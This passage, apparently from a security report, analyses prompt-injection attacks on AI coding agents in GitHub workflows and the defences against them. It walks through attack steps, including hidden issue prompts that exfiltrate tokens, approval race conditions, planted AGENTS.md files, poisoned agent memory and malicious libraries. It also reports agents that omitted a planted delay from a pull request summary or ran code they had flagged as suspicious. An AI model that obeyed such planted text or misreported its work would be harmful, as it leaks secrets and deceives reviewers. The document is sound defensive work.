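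Asking a chat assistant about a pull request can carry a similar risk, though it isn't a workflow. TechRepublic's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft* describes an attack that hid a prompt in a pull request's description. When a developer asked Copilot Chat a question, it read the prompt and worked with that developer's permissions. Those could include access to private repositories, so a developer who can read more of the organisation's code is a more useful target.

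### Opening a development environment

The RoguePilot attack, which Orca Security published in February 2026, began when a developer opened a codespace from a stranger's issue to work on it. Orca Security found that GitHub also immediately gave the issue's description to the Copilot assistant inside the codespace as its opening prompt.

Orca first tested this with a harmless visible instruction about Copilot's style of speech, which Copilot followed. It then moved to an HTML comment, so a developer reading the issue would see only a normal feature request. The full attack had five steps:

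1. The outsider opens a pull request containing a *symbolic link*, a file that points to another file. This one points to the place where the codespace keeps its access token.
2. The outsider opens an issue with hidden instructions that refer to the pull request.
3. A developer opens a codespace from the issue. Copilot follows the instructions and fetches the pull request.
4. Copilot reads the link. A safeguard was supposed to keep Copilot inside the project's folder, but it didn't check where links led, so Copilot could read the token.
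5. Copilot creates a data file that refers to a web address for a description of its format. The address belongs to the attacker and has the token attached. The editor automatically requests the address, which delivers the token.

The token usually allowed both reading and writing, and Orca says the attacker could use it to take over the repository. Copilot fetched a related pull request and the editor looked up a file format, both of which developers normally want. Neither the developer nor Copilot had to deliberately send the token to a stranger.

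The button in Orca's demonstration was labelled "Code with agent mode", so the developer would have expected an agent to take part. The developer would have had much less reason to expect the agent to start working from a stranger's text before they had typed anything. Orca recommends that vendors stop feeding issue text to agents automatically, which would let developers decide what the agent should do first.

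The Hacker News reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, patched the flaw after Orca disclosed it. Neither Orca nor The Hacker News says which step the patch blocked. Orca also suggests stopping editors from automatically fetching format descriptions, and says Cursor, another code editor, had already made this change after an earlier report.

### When another model applies the label

In the Tidebook example, a model could apply the label that was supposed to record a maintainer's decision. GitHub's suggestions could lead a real project to a similar setup. In June 2026, GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) suggested using a model to label every new issue "bug", "enhancement" or "other". GitHub's example of a label trigger, described above, starts a workflow when the "bug" label is applied. A project that used both might believe its second agent worked only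 on bugs a maintainer had confirmed, even though a model had applied every label.

No researcher appears to have published an attack on this combination, so the danger is an inference from GitHub's documentation. An attacker could report a real bug and add an instruction for the next agent. The labeller would correctly apply "bug" without being manipulated, and the instruction would then reach an agent that might be able to edit code.

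The inference holds only if the platform lets a label from an automated account start another workflow. GitHub warns of a similar chain, in which an issue or pull request opened by one automation could trigger another. To limit such chains, it requires a person with write access to approve workflow runs on pull requests that automations open. This protects the project's other workflows, but the second agent may already have read the outsider's text by then.

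GitHub's documentation says Copilot automations are available only in private and internal repositories, where a stranger normally can't open an issue. GitHub's agentic workflows, however, can run in public ones. In July 2026, GitHub added a way to review the changes these workflows make to issues, including adding labels and assigning an issue to an agent (GitHub, 2026). If the workflow's author allows it, a model can therefore assign an issue to an agent, which Copilot's rules otherwise reserve for people with write access.

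The new review step holds back changes that the model rates as less certain. GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* explains that the model rates its own confidence and that, by default, high-confidence changes take effect without review. The rating is a reasonable way to catch mislabelled issues, but a poor test of whether text is safe. A clear, accurate bug report with a hostile sentence at the end could easily get a high rating for the label "bug". An attacker might also be able to influence the rating, since the model that produces it also reads the attacker's text.

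Maintainers can choose a stricter setting that holds every change for review, as GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes. But GitHub calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can do so directly, without review.

Models can also approve code. In September 2026 GitHub introduced an option, off by default, that lets Copilot's code review approve pull requests (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). No attack on this option appears to be public either. But Isbarov and colleagues got a different reviewer, Claude, to overlook a security flaw by adding a guidance file. A project would therefore be unwise to treat a model's approval as an independent check on an outsider's code.

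A project can leave the label that starts the workflow off the list of labels a labeller may apply, as Tidebook could. It can also have the workflow check that a person with write access applied the label.

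## What if the text changes after the person has approved it?

Suppose the person who applies the label has write access, reads the whole issue and even checks its raw text for hidden comments. The model may still read something else, because applying a label doesn't freeze the issue. The outsider who opened it can go on editing it, as could happen with Tidebook's fixer:

| Time | What happens | What the issue contains |
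|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | An outsider reports the wrong tide times at Brest | A genuine bug report |
| Thursday, 14:00:00 | A maintainer who has just read the report applies "agent-fix" | A genuine bug report |
| Thursday, 14:00:02 | The outsider edits the issue | The report and a hostile instruction |
| Thursday, 14:00:05 | The fixer starts up and fetches the issue | The report and a hostile instruction |
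| Thursday, 14:00:20 | The outsider changes the issue back | A genuine bug report |

Here, a little over five seconds pass between the check and the use. Most people couldn't exploit that gap by hand, but a script can watch for the label and edit the text.

The gap exists because the fixer fetches live content, which is the pattern Wang and colleagues prefer. Fetching gives the agent the latest corrections, but the label identifies only the issue, and the design doesn't record the text the maintainer approved at two o'clock.

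Careful reading doesn't protect the maintainer when the outsider adds the instruction after approval, because it wasn't there to read. Removing hidden text doesn't help much either, since the outsider can write the instruction in plain view.

### The swap that Copilot didn't notice

GitHub released a preview of Copilot's unattended agent on 19 May 2025. Two days later, Khan reported that an outsider could change the agent's instructions after a maintainer had assigned it an issue.

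In his demonstration, the issue originally asked for a harmless document about software practices. The edited version also asked for a new workflow. Copilot wrote the workflow and pushed it to a branch inside the repository, where workflows can use the project's secrets. GitHub required a maintainer's approval for any run that Copilot started, but it didn't stop other people from starting a workflow that Copilot had written. The outsider could start it by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch, then collect the secrets and a token with write access to the repository.

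The outsider could also restore the original issue and delete the edit from its history within seconds. The issue page would then show the same reasonable request that the maintainer had assigned.

Khan hid the extra instruction inside a link's address, where most maintainers wouldn't look anyway. He argues that the race still makes the flaw more serious, because a maintainer who downloaded the raw issue before assigning it would have found nothing wrong.

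GitHub made three changes that affect this attack. Within two days of the report, it stopped pull requests against Copilot's branches from starting `pull_request_target` workflows. In July 2025 it fixed the race. On 8 December it changed `pull_request_target` for every project so that the trigger always takes its workflow file from the default branch. GitHub had announced this a month earlier in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Previously, the trigger could use a workflow file from another branch that the pull request targeted, such as a file Copilot had just written.

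The May and December changes removed a way of exploiting an edited issue, and only the July change dealt with the edit itself. Khan doesn't say how the July repair works. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* now says that Copilot receives the title, description and existing comments at the time of assignment, and doesn't see comments added to the issue later. Copilot therefore seems to work from a snapshot of the issue, which would close the gap. Khan had also sent GitHub a second report about the same general behaviour. That flaw was still exploitable when he tested it on 2 December 2025, and he has withheld the details.

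### Bots that carry a change across the line

The same weakness affects automation that contains no language model. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* begins with a bot that NVIDIA used to test outside contributions. A maintainer reviewed a pull request and posted a short comment approving it for testing. The bot then copied the contributor's code into a branch of NVIDIA's own repository. If the contributor pushed new code just after the approval, the bot copied the new code.

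An ordinary workflow run can't add or change workflow files, because GitHub's automatic token doesn't allow it. NVIDIA's bot did have that permission, so a contributor who changed a submission after approval but before the bot acted on it could use the bot to add a new workflow. BoostSecurity calls this pattern "bot-delegated", because a trusted bot makes a change that the attacker doesn't have permission to make. Its researchers confirmed the attack in a lab and reported it on 2 April 2025.

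They then found the Copilot race condition independently of Khan and put its gap at about three seconds. GitHub marked their June report as a duplicate.

Some gaps are much shorter. Google Cloud Build, a service that builds and tests software, also let a maintainer approve an outsider's pull request by posting a comment. In *Who's SHA is it Anyway* (adnanthekhan), Khan says he had to check for that comment about five times a second to win the race reliably, which he still considered easy. Google paid him $30,000, possibly because it uses Cloud Build on many of its own public projects.

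Part of the cause is that when someone comments on a pull request, GitHub sends other services the pull request's number but not the identifier of its latest *commit* (a saved snapshot of the project's files). The receiving service has to request the identifier separately, and by then there may be a newer commit. According to an entry in Red Hat's issue tracker, the company's OpenShift Pipelines product has the same weakness, but GitLab and Bitbucket include the identifier in their notices. Projects on those two sites therefore avoid this particular race.

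### Ignoring text that arrives late

An agent can ignore anything written or edited after the event that started it. This fix needs no extra work from the maintainer, and Anthropic adopted it for *Claude Code Action*. According to its change history, the component compares the time of each comment and review with the time of the trigger and drops any edited later. It has to drop the whole comment, so if a maintainer corrects a typo just after starting the agent, the agent may never read that comment.

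The cutoff originally covered comments and reviews but not titles, which the component still fetched live. The omission mattered because an issue's title alone was enough to start the attack on Cline. Anthropic later switched to the title stored in the event record. Anthropic's *Releases* lists this change under version 1.0.29.

Researchers have kept finding race conditions in the component. John Stawinski published one in February 2026. RyotaK's work included a case in which an attacker edits a trusted user's issue after it has started the workflow but before Claude reads it (The Hacker News, 2026).

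In August 2026 the security company CodeAnt reported a subtler problem, in which the cutoff worked but used the wrong time. Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, traces the problem to how the component responded when a maintainer applied a label. The component correctly checked that the person named in the event had write access. To find the cutoff, it then searched the issue's history for the newest event with the same label, without checking who had applied it.

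GitHub's *triage role* lets helpers comment and manage labels but not change code. A helper with this role couldn't start the agent. But if the helper reapplied the label after the maintainer had approved the run, the component could treat the helper's label event as the maintainer's and move the cutoff forward. In Jha's example, the maintainer applies the label at 10:01, the helper comments at 10:02, and the helper reapplies the label at 10:03. The component should have ignored the comment, but it set the cutoff at 10:03 and let the comment in.

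Jha first fed the component's code simulated replies from GitHub, and the code put the late comment into the final prompt. Jha then ran the component's copy of Claude Code against a local repository, apparently with a stand-in for the model. The maintainer asked the agent to copy the latest release-approval value from the discussion into a file, and the late comment supplied a value. The agent saved and pushed that value in all three runs. When the cutoff stayed at the maintainer's event, the agent pushed nothing.

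Because the test used a stand-in, it can't show how often Claude itself would do this. But the comment only gave a false value for a task the maintainer had really set and contained no instruction, so training a model to resist prompt injection would have given it little basis for rejecting the comment.

The flaw is narrower than Khan's, because the attacker needs a role granted by the project, the workflow must start when a label is applied, and the attacker must get the timing right. Anthropic confirmed the flaw on 13 August and rated it 7.5 out of 10. As of 24 August, Jha knew of no confirmed fix. Until there is one, projects can stop helpers from applying the label that starts the agent.

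Cutoffs have failed in other ways too. GitHub Security Lab examined a GitHub component that deploys a pull request when a maintainer posts a command. The component rejected any commit dated after the command. But a commit's date comes from the computer where it was made, so an attacker could give new code an old date.

The Jupyter Notebook project added a similar check in 2024 to stop this kind of attack. BoostSecurity found that the check looked for the time of the latest push in the wrong part of GitHub's reply and, finding nothing, let the run continue. The researcher who had reported the original problem had reviewed the fix without spotting the mistake. Jupyter disabled the workflow in November 2025.

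A cutoff therefore needs a time that the attacker can't set or change, and it has to stop the run if that time is missing. Google's fix to Cloud Build meets the first requirement because it uses the time when Google's own system saw each commit. It builds the newest commit that is at least five seconds old, which also allows for late notices from GitHub. Khan tried to bypass the fix with a false date and failed.

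### Naming the version that was approved

Recording which version the maintainer saw is safer than inferring it from a cutoff. For code, the commit's identifier works well as the record because any change to the files produces a commit with a different identifier. In its guidance for CodeQL, its tool for finding security flaws, GitHub says that workflows gated by a label or an approval should fetch a specific commit, not a branch by name. A branch name points to whatever the contributor pushed last.

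If the workflow takes the code's identifier from the event that records the label, the contributor can't swap the code after the maintainer adds it. But the contributor may have pushed a new version while the maintainer was still reading the old one, and the maintainer then approves code they never saw.

NVIDIA closed this earlier gap by making maintainers type the commit's identifier into the approval comment. Google asks for the full identifier only when a newer commit has appeared since the last check, which is less tedious. BoostSecurity prefers GitHub's formal review feature, whose event includes the maintainer's comment and the identifier of the commit they were viewing. This seems the best of the three because it ties the approval to what the maintainer saw without making them copy the identifier.

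None of this makes the approved code safe. If the maintainer overlooked a malicious line, the workflow will faithfully run that line.

A commit identifier also doesn't cover issues, comments or pull request descriptions, because they aren't part of a commit. Outsiders can edit their own without changing any identifier, so an agent that reads the approved code may still read a description that was changed after approval.

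The equivalent fix for those words is to give the model a stored copy. Claude Code Action does this with titles, and a workflow could do the same with an issue's description by using the text in the event record. The copy shows the issue as it was when the maintainer approved it, so the outsider could still edit the issue while the maintainer is reading. A stricter system would show the maintainer a saved version and pass that same version to the agent.

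Stored copies have two practical weaknesses. The record of a label event doesn't include the whole discussion, so someone has to save the relevant comments separately. And an agent with a tool for reading issues may fetch the live text halfway through the job.

GitHub's agentic workflows can instead lock the issue while the agent works. GitHub's *Triggers* presents this mainly as a way to stop several runs from changing one issue at once, and it is a limited defence against an attacker. The lock takes effect after the workflow has started, so an attacker could quickly edit the issue first. The software also doesn't lock pull requests and gives no warning of this, so a maintainer could turn the option on for a pull request workflow and wrongly believe that it was protecting the discussion.

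### Cancelling the approval

A project can also require new approval after any change. GitHub can dismiss a pull request's approvals whenever someone pushes a new commit. GitHub Security Lab found that this blocked the attack with false dates, because the attacker's push removed the pull request's approval and the deployment component would not deploy it without one. But the protection was optional, and the component's documentation listed it only as an additional good practice.

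This rule checks for commits, so editing an issue or comment wouldn't trigger it. A workflow could compare the issue with the approved version just before the agent starts, and stop if they differ. Harmless corrections would also stop the run, and somebody would have to approve it again.

BoostSecurity recommends a further check before a run can use valuable secrets. GitHub lets a project keep those secrets in a protected *environment*, which a job can't use until a named reviewer approves it. Even if a bot has planted a hostile workflow, the job has to wait for this second approval. The reviewer still needs to know which version is waiting, or this approval, like the first, could let through changes that nobody has reviewed.

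### When the approved file stays the same

A project can record the exact workflow file that a maintainer approved and use that file for the run. The run may still do something new, because a workflow file often uses other files, and those may have changed since the approval.

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this happens in 20 public repositories where an important file, usually a workflow, relies on others. For each repository, Hossen traced which files determine what the run deploys, publishes or permits, then checked up to 500 past commits. Of the 5,251 commits checked, 542 changed at least one of these files, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the important file unchanged.

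All of this was ordinary development, with no attacker involved. The exact share is uncertain because one repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also picked repositories that rely on other files, so the result doesn't describe GitHub as a whole. Still, it shows that checking only the main file can miss much of what matters.

In two of the examples, the change passed a check on the approved file. In a copy of one project, Hossen edited a file that the approved deployment workflow relied on, which gave the deployed software permission to write to a storage area it could previously only read. In another, a one-line edit to a settings file cut the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero.

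The attacker in this paper can already edit one of the supporting files, so an outsider would first need a maintainer to merge a pull request. The same reasoning still applies to agents, because a maintainer may approve a workflow that starts a coding agent without thinking about the guidance file the agent will load.

An approval can cover more or less of the repository, and each option has drawbacks. The table shows how the main options apply to Hossen's 5,251 commits.

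| What the approval covers | Commits that would require a new approval | Relevant commits it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The main file | 246 | 296 |
| Every file that the run relies on | 542 | 0 |
| The whole repository | 5,251 | 0 |

For a single run, approving the whole repository is simplest, because the run can use the exact commit that the person approved. This works poorly for a standing permission, because every new commit would cancel it. If the approval covers only the files that the run relies on, the person must be asked again after about one commit in ten, which seems tolerable for a deployment but may annoy people on a busy project.

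The hard part is listing the files. Hossen had Codex and Claude Code write approval records for four tasks, and in 59 of 62 usable runs the record covered every file that mattered. In two of the three failures, Claude Code's record left out all 42 infrastructure files that a deployment depended on. Those two records looked as valid as the others, and their checksums (short codes that reveal any change to a file) were correct for the files they did cover. Hossen concludes that an agent may propose the list, but the system checking the approval should get it from a more reliable source, such as the deployment tool's own record of what it read or a list that the project maintains and reviews.

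This method covers only files in the repository. An issue may link to a web page or an outside log, and whoever controls that content can change it after the maintainer has reviewed it, without editing the issue. No commit identifier or edit history on GitHub will record the change. The project can save a copy of the page when the maintainer approves the run, or it can keep the agent from opening links. Both options prevent the agent from reading the latest version of a log, which it may need to investigate a fault.

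## What happens when planted text is read by a later run?

With deferred reading, the planted text stays in place until a later run reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to time it carefully, as they would when changing an issue after a maintainer has approved it.

Most of the checks described so far examine the event that started the run. In deferred reading, that event may be a timer, another user's genuine bug report, or a maintainer's request about something else, so the checks find nothing suspicious in it. A defender also has to examine the places where planted text can remain until a later run reads it. In a software project, these include open issues, files left by earlier agents, guidance files in the repository, code from other projects and, for some agents, their own memory.

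### Open issues

Google publishes a workflow called gemini-scheduled-triage, in which Gemini sorts a project's issues on a timer. Google first automated triage for its own Gemini CLI project. According to Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate*, community members noticed the workflows and asked for them. In its set-up instructions, Google tells projects to copy both the scheduled workflow and the triage workflow into their repositories.

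In a typical configuration, the workflow runs every hour on a timer and puts all issues that are unlabeled or awaiting triage into a single prompt.

A hostile issue therefore appears in the same prompt as other people's legitimate reports. Wang and colleagues found that the issue numbers were not checked, so the wrong label could also end up on someone else's issue, and a maintainer investigating it would start by reading the wrong report.

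The way the scheduled workflow picks issues can undo another defence. If a project lets only trusted authors trigger its immediate triage workflow, strangers' issues stay unlabelled, and the scheduled workflow looks for unlabelled issues. The model would still read a stranger's text, up to an hour later. This is an inference from how the two workflows choose issues, not a tested attack.

A later run can read planted text without being on a schedule, because another user's action can trigger it. OpenAI's *Issue Deduplicator*, a workflow for the Codex repository, starts when someone opens an issue and searches for earlier reports of the same problem. In a copy of the workflow file on another site, it collects the 1,000 newest issues and up to 4,000 characters of each one's body. An attacker's issue could reach the model each time someone else opens an issue, until enough newer issues push it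 off the list. Closing it as spam wouldn't remove it, because the first search also covers closed issues.

Anyone who reads the project's issues could notice planted text in plain view. With an hourly timer, they have at most an hour to notice it before the next run, and perhaps nobody is awake then. With the deduplicator, they have much longer, but few people have a reason to reread a closed issue from last month.

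### Files that one agent leaves for the next

GitHub usually provides a fresh machine for each job, so leftover files disappear when the job ends. Within a job, though, all the steps share a folder. Elad Meged of the security company Novee Security showed how an attacker could use this against OpenAI's deduplication workflow, in a talk at the Black Hat USA 2026 conference. Ben Arent, who published notes on the talk, describes a workflow that ran Codex twice in one folder:

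1. The first agent read the outsider's issue and classified it. OpenAI gave this agent very little power, because it expected the text to be hostile.
2. The hostile text led the agent to write Codex's guidance file, AGENTS.md.
3. An ordinary program checked the agent's answer. The classification was valid, so the workflow continued.
4. The second agent started in the same folder and loaded AGENTS.md as operator-level instructions. It also held a GitHub token, which it needed to apply a label.

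The check in the third step worked as intended, but it covered only the answer, not the folder. Meged advises auditors of such systems to look for a decision that one component makes and a more powerful component relies on.

It is less clear how much an attacker could have done with the second agent. Arent's notes describe the first agent as having no tools, which is hard to reconcile with its writing a file. The copy of OpenAI's workflow, which may not be the version Meged attacked, does have two Codex runs in one folder, and an asterisk lets any GitHub user start them. But the token in that job can only read the repository, and a separate job posts the results. The second run also happens only if the first finds no usable duplicates, though an attacker could probably arrange that.

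SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. That count also covers Novee's findings on Anthropic's and Google's tools, so it doesn't show how many projects let one agent write another's guidance.

The outsider's issue started this whole workflow and immediately triggered the first agent. The case is relevant here because the second agent obeyed text that no outsider had posted anywhere. The same thing could happen between separate workflow runs if a project runs workflows on its own machine and reuses the folder, or if files pass through a cache, as they probably did at Cline.

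Nobody had a realistic chance to notice the file in time. It existed for perhaps a few minutes on a temporary machine and was never committed, so no reviewer would have seen it. Someone who checked the run's log afterwards could have found traces of it.

### Guidance files that a maintainer has merged

A merged guidance file lasts until somebody removes it. Suppose a Tidebook maintainer merges a bug fix in March that also adds a hostile line to AGENTS.md.

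Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, tested how Codex treats an AGENTS.md file when it runs unattended. Codex carried out the file's instructions before it began the user's request. An attacker could therefore commit a malicious line to that file in a public repository and wait for someone to run Codex there.

In June a Tidebook maintainer asks an agent to review somebody else's work. The workflow confirms with GitHub that the maintainer has write access. It may also remove comments by strangers, but that leaves the hostile line in place because the line isn't in a comment. The person who wrote the line isn't part of the event, so a check on the current contributor doesn't cover them.

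Once a planted file is merged, other protections can stop blocking it or even rank it as more trustworthy. Isbarov and colleagues got most models to follow guidance files in unmerged pull requests. A workflow can prevent that by loading only the main branch's version, but after a merge, that version is the hostile one. GitHub's integrity filter also gives merged code its highest rank, so a stranger's text moves from the lowest rank to the highest as soon as a maintainer accepts it.

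The reviewer in March had the best chance of catching the line, which appeared openly among the changes. But guidance files are only one of many places to check. Datadog Security Labs lists several other ways for a project to make an agent's machine run code, including hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments), editor tasks and environment variables. A reviewer has to check all of them, because an attacker needs to hide something in only one.

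An outsider may not need to send the pull request. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) describes a benchmark by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University, in which the attacker writes an issue and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The benchmark contains 696 hostile variants of six issues from two real Python projects. One category of attack aims to make the agent edit instruction files such as AGENTS.md.

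Across Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, 66.5% of the attacks got past every safeguard, and the figure for Codex Desktop alone was 79.2%. Daniel Vaughan notes that none of the refusals came from defences in the agent software. These rates cover every category of attack, so they don't show how often the agents changed a guidance file, but they do make that route plausible. If an agent includes such a change in its pull request, the reviewer will see the agent's name on it and may never connect it with the stranger who wrote the issue.

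A similar problem affects developers who run agents on their own computers. Agent software may ask developers whether they trust a project the first time they open it. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could keep relying on that answer after the project's configuration had changed. A developer might approve a harmless folder in January, download the latest version in May, and not be asked about the new settings that came with it.

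### Code that someone later asks an agent to examine

An attacker can also plant text in one project to harm another. Developers rely on large amounts of other people's code, and AI companies now encourage them to have agents check it for security flaws. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry's safety claims, showed in July 2026 that such a check could let an attacker in.

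In the test described in AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, the researchers added several files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up places on a map. The files included a malicious program and a script that appeared to run well-known security tools but also started that program. A short note in the README recommended the script to anyone testing the project's security.

The researchers then asked an agent to do that. It read the README, inspected the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them. The researchers had made the malicious program look safe by adding the source code of a harmless tool with the same name and copying some of that tool's text into the program. The note contained only the kind of advice that many projects give their contributors, with no suspicious orders.

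The attack worked under these conditions:

- The agent was Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, or Codex with GPT-5.5.
- It ran on Linux with no extra plugins or special configuration.
- It was in a mode where a second AI system decides which commands can run without a person's approval. Claude Code calls this auto-mode, and Codex calls it auto-review.
- The machine already had the altered library, and the user asked for a security test of it.

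Both companies present these modes as safer than letting the agent run commands without restriction. In the stricter modes, a person has to approve the commands. The researchers didn't test whether approval helps, but they doubt it would help much, because people who face constant requests tend to stop reading them.

In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified the added files as not belonging to the original library, and Opus 4.8 found that the program didn't match its supposed source code. Both ran the program anyway. A person who read those remarks before the program ran could have stopped it, but in these modes the agent didn't wait for human approval.

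The researchers report only that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", which isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. They stopped once their program was running and didn't try to escape a sandbox. They wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on the three other models, which suggests that it didn't depend on anything specific to one model.

In the demonstration, a person chose the library and started the agent, so the attack depended partly on a human. If a project has an agent check every update to the libraries it uses, a later run would read the planted text as a matter of routine. The researchers warn about this setup, though they didn't build it. The attacker would compromise a library, and the check meant to detect the compromise would run the attacker's program in each project that received the update.

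The library's maintainers might notice the added files when they arrive. If the maintainers planted the text themselves, users have to find it. In one case the researchers mention, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added an instruction for coding agents to delete its tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not.

Even reading every file in a repository may not reveal the malicious commands. Mozilla's 0DIN team built a repository whose set-up steps fetch those commands from the attacker's server only when the steps run (Help Net Security, *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*).

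### An agent's memory

Some agents keep a *memory*, a store of notes or past exchanges that the software searches when a new request comes in. A *retrieval index* works much the same way for a collection of documents. The software selects whatever resembles the request and adds it to the prompt, so the person asking doesn't choose that text and often never sees it.

*A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily an attacker could exploit this. The attacker is an ordinary user of a shared agent and can't edit its memory directly. The attacker asks a question and adds guidance that leads the agent to reason falsely, such as by treating one patient's records as another's. The agent saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less guidance, until the memory holds what looks like a normal question followed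 by the agent's own reasoning. When someone else asks about the same patient, the software retrieves that exchange as an example, and the agent may repeat the error.

The researchers tried this on agents that handled medical records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions. They got their false records into memory in more than 95% of attempts. In most of the tests, the records then produced the wrong result for over 70% of the targeted questions.

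Those rates apply to agents that save every user's exchanges in one shared memory. Separate memories for each user would stop this version of the attack, and having many genuine records on the same subject would give the agent better examples to retrieve. None of these agents worked on a software project, but a triage agent that kept notes on past issues could have the same weakness, because strangers would supply much of what it stored.

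Whoever runs the agent could inspect its memory at any time, but a false record of this kind is hard to spot because the agent wrote the reasoning itself and the question above it looks harmless.

### Keeping a record of who wrote what

*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of text came from and who has changed it. In most of these cases, some record exists but isn't included in the prompt with the text.

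| Where the text waits | What records its origin | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| An open issue | GitHub's page for the issue, which shows the author | Usually the title and body |
| A file from an earlier agent | At best, the log of the run | The file, as the owner's guidance |
| A merged guidance file | The repository's history, line by line | The file, as the owner's guidance |
| Another project's code | That project's history, if the attacker made the change there | The files in a local folder |
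| An agent's memory | The memory itself, if the software saves the user's name | A past exchange, as an example |

The copy of OpenAI's deduplication workflow shows how the record gets lost. For each earlier issue, the workflow collects the number, title, body, dates, labels and whether the issue is open, but not the author's name, although GitHub could supply it. As a result, in the file that Codex reads, an issue from an OpenAI engineer looks the same as one from a newly created account.

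In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI describes the AI Now attack as a failure of attribution. Like Willison, he thinks a model can't reliably tell whose text it is reading, and he adds that training won't fix this. But he disagrees with AI Now's wider doubts about using AI for defence, because developers can keep untrusted text away from sensitive systems and the ability to run commands.

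If he is right about models, adding the author's name to the prompt would probably help little more than a written warning does. Having ordinary code check the name before the model sees anything is safer. A scheduled workflow could leave out strangers' issues, or send them to an agent that can only suggest a label. The first option would make a deduplicator nearly useless, since most of the reports it compares come from strangers. The second would preserve more of the workflow's usefulness.

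A record can also become misleading when an agent rewrites the text. Tidebook's digest agent reads a stranger's issue and posts a summary under the project's own bot account. If another agent trusts that account, a hostile instruction that survives in the summary appears to come from the project. A workflow could prevent this by treating whatever a model writes as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text the model read, as Wang and colleagues' scanner does. In a public project, however, nearly everything an agent writes would soon count as untrusted.

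For a merged guidance file, the record is accurate but not much help, because a maintainer did approve the file. Mindgard proposes attaching trust to the contents rather than the folder, so that any change to settings that can run code needs a new approval. This would catch the file that changes in May, but not a hostile line that was already there when the developer first gave approval.

### Letting old text expire

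A project can also limit how long text stays available to its agents. It might delete memory entries after a week and keep scheduled runs from reading issues that no maintainer has touched for a month. Both limits reduce the number of future runs that can read a planted sentence. They also make it less likely that the sentence will still be available when the project gives its agents new powers.

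Expiring old text doesn't protect an hourly workflow that reads the text on the day it appears. The expiry period also has to start from a date that outsiders can't reset. If a project counts from the last activity on an issue, the attacker can keep the issue from expiring by commenting every few weeks. Counting from the creation date prevents that, but the attacker can open another issue, and the project loses track of old bugs that still matter.

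Guidance files don't go out of date in the same way, because a rule about code style may be as useful after three years as on the first day. It makes more sense to have a maintainer reread the whole file from time to time. One advantage over the original review is that the maintainer isn't also judging a bug fix.

Approvals can also expire. In its guidance on isolating coding agents, NVIDIA recommends asking the user each time an agent wants to do something that would break its isolation, such as opening a network connection. It rejects the common practice of letting an agent repeat an action once a person has allowed it. Each approval would then expire after one use, the shortest possible expiry, and people would have many more requests to read.

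### Starting each agent in a clean workspace

According to Arent, OpenAI fixed its deduplication workflow by putting the two agents, which had shared a folder, into separate jobs, each with its own fresh copy of the repository. It also made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects. After these changes, the first agent could no longer leave a guidance file for the second.

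Starting each run on a new machine with a fresh copy of the repository is a strong fix for leftover files and requires little more than the time to copy the repository again. It doesn't help with text planted elsewhere. The fresh copy still includes any hostile guidance file that a maintainer has merged, and a scheduled run still downloads the same issues as before.

A workspace that starts clean may also be contaminated during a run. NVIDIA's security testers showed this with Codex in 2025. They wrote a small program that used a malicious library, then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. Codex started in a new, isolated environment, and the agent had no internet access. When the build ran the library, the library detected that it was inside Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. Codex followed the instructions and added a five-minute delay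 to the program. The file also contained instructions to hide the delay, so Codex left it out of its summary of the pull request.

A reviewer who read the changed code rather than the summary could have seen the delay. The guidance file would have been harder to find, since it wasn't part of the repository. Deleting the environment would remove the file, but the next task would install the same library and could create the file again.

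OpenAI decided in August 2025 not to change Codex in response to the attack. It reasoned that anyone who controls a library can already run code on the machine, so the attack gives them little more. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* accepts this but points out that the attacker also gains influence over what the agent writes. That matters when the agent's work is kept after the machine is gone, as a merged pull request is.

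NVIDIA recommends pinning libraries to exact versions, scanning them before use and protecting guidance files from unexpected changes. A workflow could go further and take its guidance only from a commit that a maintainer has reviewed. The agent software would then have to ignore any guidance file that appears after the job starts, including any that the project's own build creates.

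## Do the same routes exist in e-mail, calendars and customer records?

Strangers can put text in an office worker's inbox, calendar or customer database about as easily as in a public repository. Many companies now give employees an assistant that reads these sources, and some let a model answer incoming messages by itself. Immediate triggers, human-mediated triggers and deferred reading all occur in these systems, but the person involved usually plays a smaller part. For example, an employee who asks an assistant about next week's meetings isn't making a decision about a specific item, as a maintainer does when labeling an issue.

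### An e-mail that waits for a related question

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from GitHub's Copilot, is a chatbot for an organisation's own staff. When an employee asks it something, it searches their e-mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats, then adds to the prompt whatever looks relevant. Outsiders can't use the chatbot, but they can e-mail an employee, and Copilot may later add that e-mail to a prompt.

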